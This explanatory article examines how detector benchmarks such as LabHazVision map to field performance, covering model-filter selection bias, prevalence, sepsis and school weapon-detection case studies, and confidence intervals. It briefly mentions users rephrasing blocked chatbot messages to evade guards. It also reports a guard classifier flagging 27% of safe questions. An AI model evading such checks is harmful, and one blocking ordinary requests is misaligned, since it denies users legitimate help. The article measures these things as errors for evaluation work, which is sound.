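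To avoid checking all 1,970 images by hand, Chakraborty and colleagues used a model to filter them. The filter was supposed to accept an image only if everything in the scene graph was visible and the visible hazards exactly matched the label. They tested two models on a sample of one image per scenario, which people had also judged. They chose Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which agreed with the people far more often than GPT-5.2 Pro (48.1% against 16.2%, according to an earlier version of the paper).

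The table shows the effect of the filter. The hazardous and safe counts for accepted images are totals across the paper's training, validation and test sets.

| Stage | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 164 | 230 | 394 |
| Generated images | 820 | 1,150 | 1,970 |
| Images accepted by Gemini 3 Pro | 451 | 756 | 1,207 |
| Share accepted | 55% | 66% | 61% |

Gemini rejected 45% of the hazardous images and 34% of the safe ones. The generator may have failed more often at drawing hazards, or Gemini may have missed hazards that were there. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini missed some. They show images of torn gloves and a chemical spill that it wrongly rejected, attribute the errors to its limited sensitivity to fine detail, and list 125 rejected images that people considered valid. They are also reviewing rejected images by hand to restore the good ones.

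Each wrong acceptance may add a mislabeled image to the benchmark. With agreement this low, an assessor should ask for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections to be reported separately, or have people relabel a random sample of the accepted images without seeing the scenario.

### Why the Gemini lead is hard to interpret

Chakraborty and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives each model's results from images alone, and its F1 from the scene graph alone, without the inherent risks.

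| Model | Answers missing, image only | Precision, image only | Recall, image only | F1, image only | F1, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58% | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
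| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Always-flag baseline | 0% | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The two Gemini models lead the image-only test by a wide margin. They may be better at reading images. But Gemini 3 Pro also selected the test images by checking whether it could identify the right hazards in them, which is close to the task in the test.

Suppose Gemini and a rival each recognise 70% of valid hazardous images, and their misses are unrelated. The filter keeps 95% of the images in which Gemini recognises the hazard and 40% of the others. Gemini's recall on the remaining images is then

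(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.85,

while the rival's is still 0.70. The filter has produced a 15-point lead between two equally good detectors. The real effect could be much smaller, because models tend to find the same images difficult, and removing those images would help every model. Gemini also had the scene graph and the label when it acted as the filter, so it may have accepted many images that it would misjudge as a detector.

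Research on whether models favour their own answers does not settle the question. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured this tendency in 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three were close to neutral. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the graders' uncertainty. Both papers also studied grading answers, which is different from choosing test cases. The closest evidence is in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), which measured self-bias in translation tests whose source texts were generated by the models. For Gemini and Claude, the bias was smaller when the source texts were more varied.

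An evaluator could test LabHazVision for a selection effect by having people, or a model from another company, select from the same 1,970 images and then comparing the rankings. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, did a similar check by recalculating its results under each of its judging models, and found no strong sign that the judges favoured models from their own families. The evaluator could also score the models on the 125 valid images that Gemini rejected. If the Gemini models' lead is much smaller on those images than on the accepted ones, the filter probably contributed to it.

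### Answers left out of the score

Flagging every image in the full set would give an F1 of 0.54, because 37.4% of the images are hazardous. LLaVA and Llama score below this baseline from images alone. Claude and Mistral score only 0.07 to 0.08 above it, but unlike a program that flags everything, they miss more than half of the hazards and raise few false alarms.

Llama's score also needs correcting for excluded answers. Chakraborty and colleagues asked the models to answer in JSON, a structured text format, and excluded any answer that did not follow the format from the F1 calculation. They report the share of excluded answers separately and warn that it was high for Llama's apparently good result on cryogenic liquids, such as liquid nitrogen. Llama's F1 there was 0.87, the highest of the seven models from images alone, but 76% of its answers were excluded.

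If an installed system raises no alarm when its answer is unreadable, every missing answer on a hazardous image is a missed hazard. The last column applies this rule to Llama's published precision and recall, assuming that answers were missing equally often for hazardous and safe images.

| Llama 3.2 test | Answers missing | Published F1 | F1 if missing answers raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of cryogenic liquids | 76% | 0.87 | 0.32 |
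| All images | 58% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| All images, writing a scene graph first | 97% | 0.71 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the published F1 of 0.71 is based on about 35 of the 1,207 images. Those 35 may also be unusually easy, if the model tends to break the output format on complicated scenes.

Medical researchers have a stricter rule for this problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends an "intention to diagnose" analysis, which counts an unclear result as a false negative if the patient has the condition and as a false positive if not. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied this rule to ChatGPT's inconclusive answers about 300 masses, and reported the figures without those answers as a secondary analysis. For a camera system, the evaluator should count an unreadable answer according to what the installed software would do with it. For example, if the software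 sends the image to a person, an unreadable answer on a safe image has about the same effect as a false alarm.

Scores by subject also depend on how common hazards are in each subject. Chakraborty and colleagues report that physics and cryogenic liquids were harder than the other subjects, but physics may have scored lower partly because fewer of its images contain hazards. LLaVA apparently reported no hazards in any image, so its average error in counting hazards should equal the average number of hazards per image. That error was 0.28 in physics, so at most 28% of the physics images can contain a hazard. A detector with the same recall and false-positive rate in every subject would therefore have a lower F1 in physics than on the full set.

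### One camera, one hazard in a hundred images

The paper's appendix gives precision and recall, from which an assessor can work out the false-positive rate. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of 0.86 means it correctly detected about 388 of the 451 hazardous images. Its precision of 0.87 means it also raised about 58 false alarms, or 7.7% of the 756 safe images. The table projects this result and two results for Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, to a camera with hazards in 1% of its images. The second Qwen3 result used a prompt that required the model to write its own scene graph from the image before deciding.

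| Model | F1 on LabHazVision | False-positive rate | Hazards found per 10,000 images (of 100) | False alarms per 10,000 images | F1 at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 7.7% | 86 | about 760 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.68 | 0.6% | 52 | about 60 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B, scene graph first | 0.78 | 11.3% | 76 | about 1,120 | 0.12 |

Gemini's F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.18, which is now lower than Qwen3's, and about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Gemini finds 34 more hazards than Qwen3 but raises about 700 more false alarms, so it would still be the better choice for an operator who considers one miss worse than about 20 false alarms.

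Prompting Qwen3 to write a scene graph first raised its F1 on the benchmark by 0.10, and Chakraborty and colleagues present this kind of prompting as an improvement. At 1% prevalence, the same prompting would cut Qwen3's F1 to a quarter of its value without the scene graph, because the model would raise about 44 more false alarms for each additional hazard it found.

Assuming that both rates would hold for a real camera is probably optimistic, because the generated safe scenes are so tidy. The benchmark also has fewer independent cases than images, because up to five images show the same scenario. If all 451 hazardous images were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall would be 82% to 89%. If the images of each scenario were nearly identical, the interval would widen to about 80% to 90%, because the hazardous images come from at most 164 scenarios.

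### Text input and image input

All seven models scored higher when given the scene graph as text than when given the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 fell from 0.94 with text to 0.62 with images, and even Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about laboratory safety but have difficulty extracting objects and their relationships from images.

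This gap is one of the study's best-supported findings. It appears in models from several companies, and differences in prevalence can't explain it because both tests use the same scenarios and labels. Gemini's filtering can't easily explain it either, since selecting images that show their hazards clearly should make the image test easier.

The size of the gap is less certain. A scene graph contains only the key objects and describes their condition in words, such as "exposed" or "broken", so much of the work of finding the hazard is already done. GPT-5 also wrote both the graph and the label from the same text, which makes them likely to match. An image that Gemini wrongly accepted may not show the hazard, and a detector that correctly calls it safe is scored as missing a hazard. Better human checking of the images would show how much of the gap comes from wrongly accepted images.

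### Training a model and testing it on 21 photographs

Chakraborty and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap through training. Their method, SAGA, makes a model write a scene graph of the image before giving its verdict. For each training image, the model generates eight answers. A program gives each answer up to two points for following the required format and two for the correct label, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Training also pushes the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, towards the region that matters for the verdict. Nano Banana Pro supplied a mask of that region for each image.

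They trained small versions of Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, and report that image-only F1 nearly doubled on LabHazVision. They kept all images of a scenario in the same split, so the gain is good evidence that the method improves these models on images of this kind. But the training and test images came from the same generator and filter, so the models may have learned features of those images as well as how to detect hazards. Unreadable answers also do not count towards F1, so the scores before and after training may cover different images.

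Chakraborty and colleagues had only 21 real photographs to use as an independent check, 13 showing a hazard and 8 showing a compliant laboratory. They report that SAGA raised F1 about threefold on this set, which they call "mini". The best trained model found 7 of the 13 hazards and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 14 / 20 = 0.70. Flagging all 21 photographs as hazardous would give an F1 of 26 / 34 = 0.76.

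The trained model could still be far more useful than a program that flags everything, because its flags help distinguish hazardous photographs from safe ones. All seven of its flags fell on hazardous photographs, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time if the flags were unrelated to the hazards, although this figure does not adjust for picking the best of several results. The program that flags everything has the higher F1 only because 62% of the photographs are hazardous. On a camera with hazards in 1% of images, its F1 would be 0.02.

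But 21 photographs are too few to establish how well the trained model would perform in a laboratory. An exact method for small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.81 for its recall and an upper limit of 0.37 for its false-positive rate. If the true recall is 7 in 13 and hazards appear in 1% of images, the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from about 1.5%, at a false-positive rate of 0.37, to 100%, at a rate of zero.

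The most useful addition would be a large sample of ordinary images from working laboratories, taken on many days by several cameras, labelled by people and not filtered by any model. Nearly all of the images would be safe, so nobody would need to stage a hazard. If the trained model raised no false alarms on 1,000 independent safe images, the upper limit for its false-positive rate would fall from 37% to about 0.4%. Suitable footage may be obtainable, since Xu and Zhao (2026), in *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception*, tested their own safety monitor on videos of molecular biology work. Measuring recall precisely would take longer because it also requires real hazards, but testing all the models on ordinary images first would show which ones raise few enough false alarms for staff to keep them switched on.

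## Checking the score against performance in real use

An operator can measure a detector's performance at the site where it will work, usually in three stages. First the detector runs without anyone seeing its alarms, then it raises alarms in a trial, and after launch someone keeps checking it. Each later stage can reveal failures that the earlier ones can't.

### Silent running, trials and monitoring

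In silent running, the detector processes live footage or messages and records what it would have flagged, but nobody receives an alarm. Staff continue their usual inspections, and reviewers later compare the detector's record with what happened. Because false alarms do no harm, the operator can set the threshold using the site's own cases, then check it on later ones. The operator also needs a rule for responding to serious hazards that only the detector detected, such as a solvent leak, even if responding disrupts the measurement.

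Running a detector silently, without sounding alarms or blocking messages, can't show how people will respond to it. Once it is live, staff may ignore its alarms, and users may rephrase blocked messages to get them through.

A prospective trial tests these responses. The operator chooses the outcome to measure in advance, switches the alarms on in some places, ideally chosen at random, and compares them with places where the alarms are off. The outcome has to be common enough for a difference to show. Suppose each laboratory has four spills a year that go unattended for more than ten minutes, and alarms halve that number. Twenty laboratories with alarms would record about 40 such spills in a year, clearly fewer than the 80 or so in twenty laboratories without them. If all forty laboratories together had only one or two injuries from spills, comparing injuries would not show whether the alarms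 helped.

After launch, the operator can track the number of flags per camera and the share that reviewers confirm, and can rerun a fixed set of test cases after every software update. A drop in flags may mean fewer hazards or a dirty lens. Occasionally staging a mock hazard in front of the camera helps distinguish the two and tests whether anyone responds to the alarm.

### Estimating misses among unflagged cases

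Precision is fairly easy to measure in real use because people review the flagged cases anyway. Recall is harder because the missed hazards are among the cases nobody reviewed. If an operator counts only the misses that later caused trouble, recall will look too high.

As in a fair audit of labels, the remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. Suppose a service processes 1,000,000 items and flags 5,000, of which 1,000 are hazardous. Reviewers label 10,000 of the 995,000 unflagged items and find two hazards. The estimates are

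misses = 2 / 10,000 × 995,000 = 199

recall = 1,000 / (1,000 + 199) = 0.83.

Two hazards are very few to base an estimate on, so the 95% interval for recall is wide.

| Unflagged items checked | Hazards found | Estimated misses (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 (0 to 367) | 1.00 (0.73 to 1.00) |
| 10,000 | 2 | 199 (24 to 719) | 0.83 (0.58 to 0.98) |
| 100,000 | 20 | 199 (122 to 307) | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) |

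At ten seconds per item, the smaller sample takes about 28 hours to review and the larger one about 280. A second person should confirm every hazard the reviewers find, because if reviewers wrongly label one safe item in 10,000 as hazardous, those errors would make up about half of these apparent misses.

F1 is almost useless for tracking recall here. Its estimated value is 0.32, and it would rise only from 0.30 to 0.33 as recall rose from 0.58 to 0.98, because the 4,000 false alarms largely determine the score.

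Reviewers can find misses faster by concentrating on items that scored just below the threshold, but they still need to sample the rest. Suppose they check 4,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged items and 6,000 of the other 975,000. Even if they find no hazards among those 6,000, there could still be as many as about 600 misses in the 975,000.

Evaluators can also estimate recall from hazards that people found without the detector's help. If routine inspections find 50 hazards in view of the cameras and the detector had flagged 40 of them, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. This estimate is probably too high, because obvious hazards tend to be easier for both inspectors and the detector to find.

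### The Epic sepsis model

Some of the best field evidence on detectors comes from detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because hospital records contain later test results for both flagged and unflagged patients. Epic Systems, a US maker of health-record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts clinicians when the score is high.

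Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, recall was 33% and precision 12%, for an F1 of about 0.18. Flagging every patient would give 0.13. The model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of patients. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that the model "had only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

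Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The mix of patients also mattered, since the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Its AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026), so no single hospital's result could represent them all.

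Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes two changes that address these problems: hospitals train the new model on their own patients' data, and the model learns from a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems after the new version went live. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. To compare sites, they set each site's threshold to give 60% recall. The F1 scores in the table are calculated from recall and the published precision.

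| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| F1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Prevalence explains why MetroHealth had lower precision than Oregon despite having the highest AUC. If 6.4% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, as in Oregon, the prevalence formula gives a precision of about 50%. Prevalence can't explain Michigan's result, because sepsis was slightly more common there than at Emory but precision was half as high. Michigan's patients were probably harder to classify, and the model also had more chances to raise a false alarm there, because the median patient received 93 scores, compared with 16 at Emory.

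The thresholds also differed widely. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60% recall, so its recall would have been below 60% if it had used Emory's threshold of 37.

The recall of 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the model's recall there from 60% to 42%.

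The alerts may also have influenced the labels. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. An unnecessary alert could therefore be counted as correct, and sepsis that went untreated would not be counted as a miss. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. Wong and colleagues say it would have been ideal to run both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

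Even the improved version needed 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts but would not make them more accurate. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

### Weapon detection in US schools

Several companies sell software that scans footage from a school's existing cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced one such system, made by Omnilert, in 2023. By November 2025, the system had sent staff thousands of alerts, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police, according to a state inspector general's report described by The Baltimore Banner.

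Almost all of the alerts were therefore unnecessary for the police, but the detector may have had a very low false-alarm rate per camera. If it raised 5,000 alerts in 18 months on 7,000 cameras, the average camera raised one about every two years. Guns are so rare in schools that most alerts are false alarms even at this rate.

On 20 October 2025, the system flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

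- At 7:04 p.m. the system issued the alert.
- By 7:06 p.m. safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 p.m. the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23 p.m. the first officer arrived.

Police drew their guns on the student. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that he and three others sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. The complaint alleges that officers handcuffed and searched them.

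The human check corrected the detector's mistake within two minutes, but the correction did not reach everyone who acted on the alert. The inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only later. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, and investigators couldn't confirm who had attended training. A detector with a higher F1 might have avoided this false alarm, but someone could still have missed the cancellation of the next one.

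The cause of the original error is also disputed. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general pointed to the position and angle of the student's hand. A developer would need to know which explanation is right before deciding which safe cases to add to a benchmark.

In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a classmate and himself while an Omnilert system was running. *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (Undark, 2026) reports that, according to Omnilert, the gun was never visible to a camera running the software. Recall on images of visible guns would not have revealed this kind of failure, which depends on where the cameras are and which ones run the detector.

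Reports of successful detections don't show how well AI gun detection systems work. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes, a vendor, told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Neither figure includes the guns the systems missed. Beidi Dong, a criminologist interviewed by Undark, said that the algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how valid they are in the real world.

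In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv, whose walk-through scanners were in more than 800 schools, of falsely claiming that they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing, and that raising the sensitivity afterwards led to a 50% false-alarm rate. The proposed settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its detection accuracy, false-alarm rates or test results, and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Because the case was settled, no court tested the FTC's figures.

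New York tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations in 2024. Police carried out 2,749 scans, recorded 118 false positives and recovered 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News. If each knife was one correct alarm, precision was 12 / 130, or about 9%, and F1 was at most 0.17, even if the scanners missed no weapons. Recall can't be estimated from these figures because that would require searching people who passed without an alarm. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* adds that police did not say how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused a search.

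### Causes of a gap and their remedies

Field results can be worse than benchmark results for several reasons, and a better benchmark fixes only some of them.

| Cause | Example | What a better benchmark can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prevalence | Mostly false gun alerts in schools | Publish recall and false-positive rate, so that readers can recalculate precision |
| Different case mix | Lower precision at Michigan than at Emory | Sample cases from the site and report results by type |
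| Changed equipment or language | A new camera, or messages in another language | Cover the known variations, with new tests after each change |
| People adapting to the detector | Users rephrasing blocked requests | Include attempts at evasion, which soon become outdated |
| Staff ignoring or over-trusting alarms | Police response to a cancelled alert | Very little, since this requires a trial, drills or monitoring |

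An assessor can check the effect of prevalence first because this takes only arithmetic. At 1% prevalence, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% should have a precision of about 15%. If its precision is 6% and its recall is still 90%, the false-positive rate must be about 14%, so prevalence can't be the only cause of the low precision.

The assessor can then compare both rates within each type of case. If they match the benchmark for mopped floors and for dry floors separately, the overall rates differ because the site has more mopped floors. If they don't, the assessor can film the same scenes with the old and new cameras, or have the same messages translated. Adaptation usually appears as a decline over time, but other changes, such as the newer generators in the deepfake tests, can also cause a decline.

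Frequent false alarms can also make staff less responsive. Suppose one detector has a recall of 90%, but raises so many false alarms that staff act on only 60% of its correct alarms. Another has a recall of 75%, and staff act on 95% of its correct alarms. Staff would then act on 54% of hazards with the first detector and 71% with the second.

Trusting a detector too much can also lead staff to miss hazards. Suppose a technician notices 70% of spills unaided, and a camera system finds 80%. If their misses are independent, together they find 94%. If the technician stops looking because the camera is there, the laboratory finds only 80%. Neither effect appears in silent running, so a trial should record what staff did as well as what the detector flagged.

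### Flag rates from live traffic

The operator of a chatbot can publish the share of real messages that its guard classifier flags without labelling any of them. This share depends on prevalence (p), recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f):

flag rate = pr + (1 − p)f.

If harmful messages are rare and the guard flags 0.5% of all messages, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.5%. A benchmark with a few hundred safe messages couldn't establish that limit as firmly. But the flag rate doesn't show what share of harmful messages the guard catches, which could be nearly all or none. The developer should also state whether the flag rate includes refusals by the chatbot itself, which may decline requests that the guard let through.

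Data from real traffic can also be used to estimate how often the failures measured by a benchmark would occur in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, multiplied the share of harmful requests that a chatbot failed to refuse on a benchmark by the prevalence of such requests in WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. But sexual requests made up 5.93% of WildChat queries, compared with 0.79% for violence or extremism. The estimated number of unrefused requests was therefore about 115 per 10,000 queries for sexual content and 12 for violence or extremism.

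This calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones. WildChat's users may also differ from those of another service, and the calculation does not account for severity. Yu and colleagues present the result as an illustration of scale rather than a precise estimate of risk.

A review of 210 AI safety benchmarks found that links between scores and real use are uncommon. Only 38% of the benchmarks explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulation or social standard. Few tried to calibrate their scores against a real-world quantity, although the review gives no count. A notable exception, according to the review, is MEDFAIR, which connects fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance.

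Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% used a simple proportion of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Just 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The review also found that 68% were based on isolated, single-turn exchanges, so they could not show how a user might adapt over a conversation. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

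One proposal is to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in service and add a safety margin, as engineers do. This makes sense if the benchmark's cases are unusually easy, but a benchmark made up of determined attacks may have a higher failure rate than ordinary traffic. An operator can find out which applies by labelling a sample of real traffic and comparing the failure rates.

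### When benchmark rankings hold in the field

A benchmark builder might reply that the scores are only meant for comparing systems. On this view, it doesn't matter if every detector does worse in the field, as long as the best one on the benchmark is also the best in the field.

Results for the Epic model give this reply some support. The second version did better than the first in Epic's own tests, and in the 2026 study it did better on every measure, at every threshold and at all four health systems. Epic's figures for the new version were also realistic, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests compared with 0.82 to 0.92 in the field. The stable ranking in the ImageNet replication also supports the reply.

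The Epic comparison involved only two models from one company, and the new one was much better, so it gives little evidence about whether a ranking would hold for several detectors with similar scores. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the top-ranked model is good enough to use. Hospitals that chose the better sepsis model still had to decide whether they could handle it when 74% to 87% of its alerts were false.

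An operator choosing between two detectors can compare them by running both silently on the same traffic. Only the items on which they disagree need labels because, as on a benchmark, the rest don't help distinguish the detectors. Suppose detector A alone flags 2,000 items, of which 150 are hazardous, and detector B alone flags 1,000, of which 50 are hazardous. A finds 100 more hazards than B but raises 900 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss is worse than nine false alarms.

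## Deriving a failure rate for the system in service

Before installing a detector, a buyer can't observe its failures in service, so the first estimate of its failure rate has to come from test results. The assessor works out how uncertain each error rate is, then combines the rates with the number of hazards and the performance of the other safeguards at the site.

### Intervals for recall and the false-positive rate

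COGNIT-Guard is a guard classifier for Chinese-language legal and compliance questions. It has to block harmful requests but let through genuine questions, such as whether an online post would break criminal law. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports a test on 607 requests, 369 harmful and 238 safe. The classifier missed 6 harmful requests and raised 1 false alarm, for an F1 of 0.99.

One false alarm is very little evidence about a rate. The exact method, also called Clopper-Pearson, sets the upper limit at the false-positive rate where so few false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is f, the chance of at most one false alarm in 238 independent cases is

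(1 − f)^238 + 238f(1 − f)^237.

This equals 0.025 when f is about 2.3%. The lower limit is the rate at which one or more false alarms would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Measure | Test result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1 of 238 | 0.42% | 0.01% to 2.3% |
| Miss rate | 6 of 369 | 1.6% | 0.6% to 3.5% |
| F1 | 7 errors, 363 correct detections | 0.990 | 0.980 to 0.996 |

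The measured rate would produce about 4,200 false alarms per million safe requests, and the upper limit would produce about 23,000. If 1% of requests are harmful, the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from 30% to 99%. As with TWGuard, this uncertainty barely affects F1 on the test, which would still have been 0.98 with five or six false alarms instead of one.

Chen's published interval for the false-positive rate uses the Wilson method and has nearly the same upper limit. The usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p) / n), gives −0.4% to 1.2%, so the lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is about half as high as it should be. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested such formulas on simulated data. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true rate, the textbook formula's "95%" intervals often contained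 the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The exact and Wilson methods were much more accurate.

Anglin's simulations also show how many hazardous cases a test needs. If a detector's true recall is 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 145 cases, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes about 560.

None of these intervals allows for a change in the kinds of cases the model receives. Chen also ran the model on 2,100 questions adapted from SafetyBench-ZH, a Chinese safety test. It flagged 380 of the 1,406 safe questions, or 27%, which is more than ten times the upper limit from the first test. The published accuracy implies that it found only 167 of the 694 unsafe questions, for an F1 of 0.27. A version trained with 458 more general examples still flagged 19.8% of the safe questions. Converting multiple-choice questions into requests may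 have caused part of the decline, but the different mix of cases clearly mattered more than sampling error.

### Intervals for F1 and for related cases

Because F1 is not a simple proportion of cases, evaluators usually estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap. For a test of 607 cases, a program draws 607 cases at random from the originals, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates F1 for that sample. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

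Bootstrapping works badly when a detector makes few errors. If the detector makes none on the test set, every resample has an F1 of 1 and the interval has no width. Anglin simulated tests with 30 to 100 cases, 10% of them positive, and found that the share of ordinary bootstrap intervals containing the true F1 rarely reached 90%. Adding one imaginary case to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling raised that share to close to 95%.

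The F1 interval in the table comes from a shortcut. If J is TP / (TP + FP + FN), then F1 is 2J / (1 + J), so an exact interval for J can be converted into one for F1. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) reports that most studies omit a confidence interval for F1, and that several methods in use produce inaccurate or impossible limits.

All of these methods assume independent cases, but images of the same scenario, like those in LabHazVision, are related. Survey statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. With B cases per scenario, it is roughly

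1 + ρ(B − 1),

where ρ is 0 if results within a scenario are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a detector finds the hazard in 180 of 200 images, which show 40 scenarios with five images each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 200 images provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. The interval for recall widens from 85–93% to about 81–95%. Anglin recommends a further small correction when there are few scenarios.

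For F1, the program can resample whole scenarios instead of single images. *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical statements, similarly resampled whole source entries because statements from the same answer are related. For each comparison between two systems, it calculated both F1 scores on the same resamples, so errors the two systems shared largely cancelled out. Of 42 differences in F1, 17 had intervals that excluded zero.

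Resampling whole scenarios can still understate the uncertainty. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, 95% intervals from resampling people contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Resampling people and then the texts within each person raised this to 94.7%. With about three texts per person, resampling in two stages made the intervals slightly too wide.

### The rule of three

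A system that misses nothing in testing may still miss hazards in service. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent hazardous cases is (1 − m)^n, or roughly e^(−mn). This chance falls to 5% when mn reaches 3.0. After n cases without a miss, the assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

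The rule of three also applies to false alarms. Chen reports a false-positive rate of 0.00% for a two-stage version of COGNIT-Guard, but the live test had only 48 safe requests, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 hazardous cases without a miss, and more if the detector misses any.

| Misses in the test | Hazardous cases needed |
|---|---|
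| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Before testing starts, the assessor should set the number of cases and the number of misses allowed. A developer who can keep adding cases until the result is good enough will pass too often.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A larger test that allows a few misses is less likely to fail a good detector by chance.

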